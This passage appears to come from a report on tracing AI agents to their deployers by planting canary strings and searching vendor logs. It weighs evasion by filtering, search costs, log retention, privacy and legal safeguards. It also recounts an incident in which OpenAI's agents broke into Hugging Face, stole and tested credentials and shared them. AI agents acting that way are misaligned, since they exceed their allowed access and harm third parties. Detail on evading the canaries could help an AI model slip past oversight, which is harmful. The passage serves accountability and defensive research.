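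In the cyber experiment, the researchers added a filter designed to remove the codes. The agent then succeeded in four of 45 runs, down from 23. The filter still let 77 percent of the codes in file names and 70 percent of those in visible text reach the model. A deployer using it would have lost most of the agent's usefulness and might well have been identified anyway.

The evidence is weaker for semantic canaries. Rewriting the pages lowered the agent's success rate only from 42 to 31 percent, and with 45 runs on each side, that gap could be due to chance. The chat and web results concern detection and do not measure how the rewriting affected the agent's performance. Qwen 3.5-9B is also a small model, and a more capable agent might cope better with missing information. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge testing few models and few kinds of filter. A criminal can also avoid the vendor's logs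 by running an open-weight model privately.

### The cost of searching

The vendor only has to search the sessions logged around the recorded time. Chocron and colleagues timed exact searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Vendors store text as tokens, the numbered pieces of words that a model works with, and searching these directly was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter.

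A large vendor would have many more than 13,000 sessions to search, but it could split the logs among many machines. Exact searches would probably be practical at that scale, though nobody has shown this on a vendor's real systems. The experiments did not time a complete request, which includes the authority's checks and the vendor's review and would probably take much longer than the search.

Semantic searches need more preparation. The chat classifier uses the model's internal activity, which consists of 6,656 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, 100,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens would fill about 13 terabytes. The vendor would have to save this data as the agents worked and would probably delete it soon afterwards, so it might be gone by the time a request arrived. The vendor could instead run a classifier on the stored text, as in the web experiment, but this would take more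 computing at the time of the request.

### When the agent has gone or the log is missing

Many victims notice an agent only after it has left, when it is too late to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues let the authority use text that the agent has already read, provided the text is long enough to be unique within the search window. This works for a site that showed the agent text that other visitors did not see, such as an order number or a secret key. The appliance shop shows every visitor the same dishwasher page, so the authority could not use that page to tell Larkfield's agents from other readers.

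Searching past text also requires the vendor to have kept it. Some vendors offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store prompts and answers after processing them. Other logs expire on a schedule. A victim that discovers a breach after 83 days, as Services Australia did, may be too late to have the logs searched, even with a perfect canary.

A vendor could still search for a new canary without storing conversations. The authority would register the canary before planting it, and the vendor would check text as it arrived, saving only the account and time of any match. Vendors already run automatic safety checks on live text, so this is technically plausible, but a zero-retention contract might not permit the extra check. The check also would not cover anything the agent had read before the authority registered the canary.

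If the logs are gone, investigators may have only what the agent wrote. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines who is accountable for a harmful answer from a system of several agents when only that answer remains. Identifying the deployer's account from the text alone is harder. Some models leave a hidden statistical mark in their text, but it shows which model wrote the text, not which of the vendor's customers was using it.

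The authority also has to work out which vendor to ask. Fingerprinting the model can suggest where to start, and the authority can send the same canary to several vendors. This adds little risk of a false match if the canary is a long exact string, but with a semantic canary, each additional vendor adds innocent sessions that might match. As with signatures, the account may belong to an intermediary, which would then have to search its own records. A company that hosts open-weight models for others could also answer requests if it keeps logs.

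### Who may request a search

Searching for a canary means examining the conversations of many innocent people. An automatic search for a long random code reveals almost nothing about them, because the vendor learns only that the code is absent. A semantic search is more intrusive. The patterns in the chat experiment include ways of speaking that innocent people share, so the vendor's staff may have to read some flagged conversations to rule them out. Vendors should therefore use exact strings whenever they can and keep semantic searches for serious harm that appears deliberate.

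Someone could also invent a complaint to unmask a lawful deployer. A shop that dislikes a consumer group's price checks could put a code on its pages, claim that an agent had overloaded its site and ask whose agent it was. The canary would correctly identify the account whose agent read the page, but it would not show that any harm had occurred. The authority would need other evidence, such as server logs connecting the same visits to the overload. It should also compare the time of the match with the time of the recorded visit, because someone could copy the code to another page and cause an innocent agent to read it there.

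Chocron and colleagues' main safeguard is to let only registered authorities make requests. The vendor authenticates each request, keeps a record for auditors, and reviews the case before it discloses a name or acts against an account. Chocron and colleagues compare the authority to national agencies that pass on incident reports for the public. A national cyber response team could act as the authority for the appliance shop, but it would need staff who could respond before the agents left.

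A registered authority still needs a legal basis for its request. A police agency may need a warrant, and a company acting as the authority may have no right to a customer's name. The vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by warning the deployer itself and disclosing nothing to the authority, though that would be a poor choice if the deployer is a criminal.

The results of a log search may later serve as evidence in court, where the deployer could argue that the vendor had altered the log. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool use and other events. A signature would let a court check whether anyone had changed a record after signing, but it would not by itself reveal that the vendor had left out a whole session.

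### A vendor that is also the deployer

Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest, because a false answer would expose it to legal trouble and damage its reputation. This is reasonable when the vendor is searching for a customer's agent, but if the agent is the vendor's own, an honest answer may damage its reputation instead.

An honest vendor can also miss its own agents if it searches only customer accounts. A request should therefore cover the vendor's research and testing as well as its customers, and the reply should list the systems searched. An auditor could test whether the search covers internal use by having one of the vendor's internal agents read a canary, then sending the vendor an ordinary request to find that canary.

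In July 2026 Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It would therefore have had to send a canary to several vendors. Even at OpenAI, a search limited to customer accounts would have found nothing.

Hugging Face did have suitable strings. It disclosed unauthorized access to "several credentials used by our services", and a long private credential works as a lexical canary even though nobody planted it. According to OpenAI, the agents posted credentials from a Hugging Face server on their message board 26 minutes after the first leak on 11 July, so the strings had very probably passed through a model by then.

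If Hugging Face had cancelled these credentials on 13 July and sent them to the main vendors that day, a full search at OpenAI could have connected the two companies about a week before 20 July. The records seem to have existed, since OpenAI later reviewed millions of its models' past runs. The agents shared the credentials with one another, so the search would probably have matched many sessions, but all of those sessions would have led to OpenAI. The 14 user tokens the agents found in a public dataset would have been much worse canaries, since anyone else who read the dataset could also have had them.

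A similar match in the opposite direction, starting from the agents' stored files, eventually connected the two investigations. A search of the model's text would have missed some of the stolen material, because an agent can copy a file without reading it. For example, the agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file, which is far too large for a model to read in full, although the file's name might have appeared in the logs.

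A fake cloud credential placed in the server's configuration beforehand could have saved more time. The agents would probably have collected it with the real ones. They did test what they stole, since one reported on the message board that a pair of cloud-storage credentials was valid. An attempt to use the fake could have alerted Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July, two days before its staff are thought to have noticed the intrusion. It could also have given Hugging Face a string that was safe to send to every vendor.
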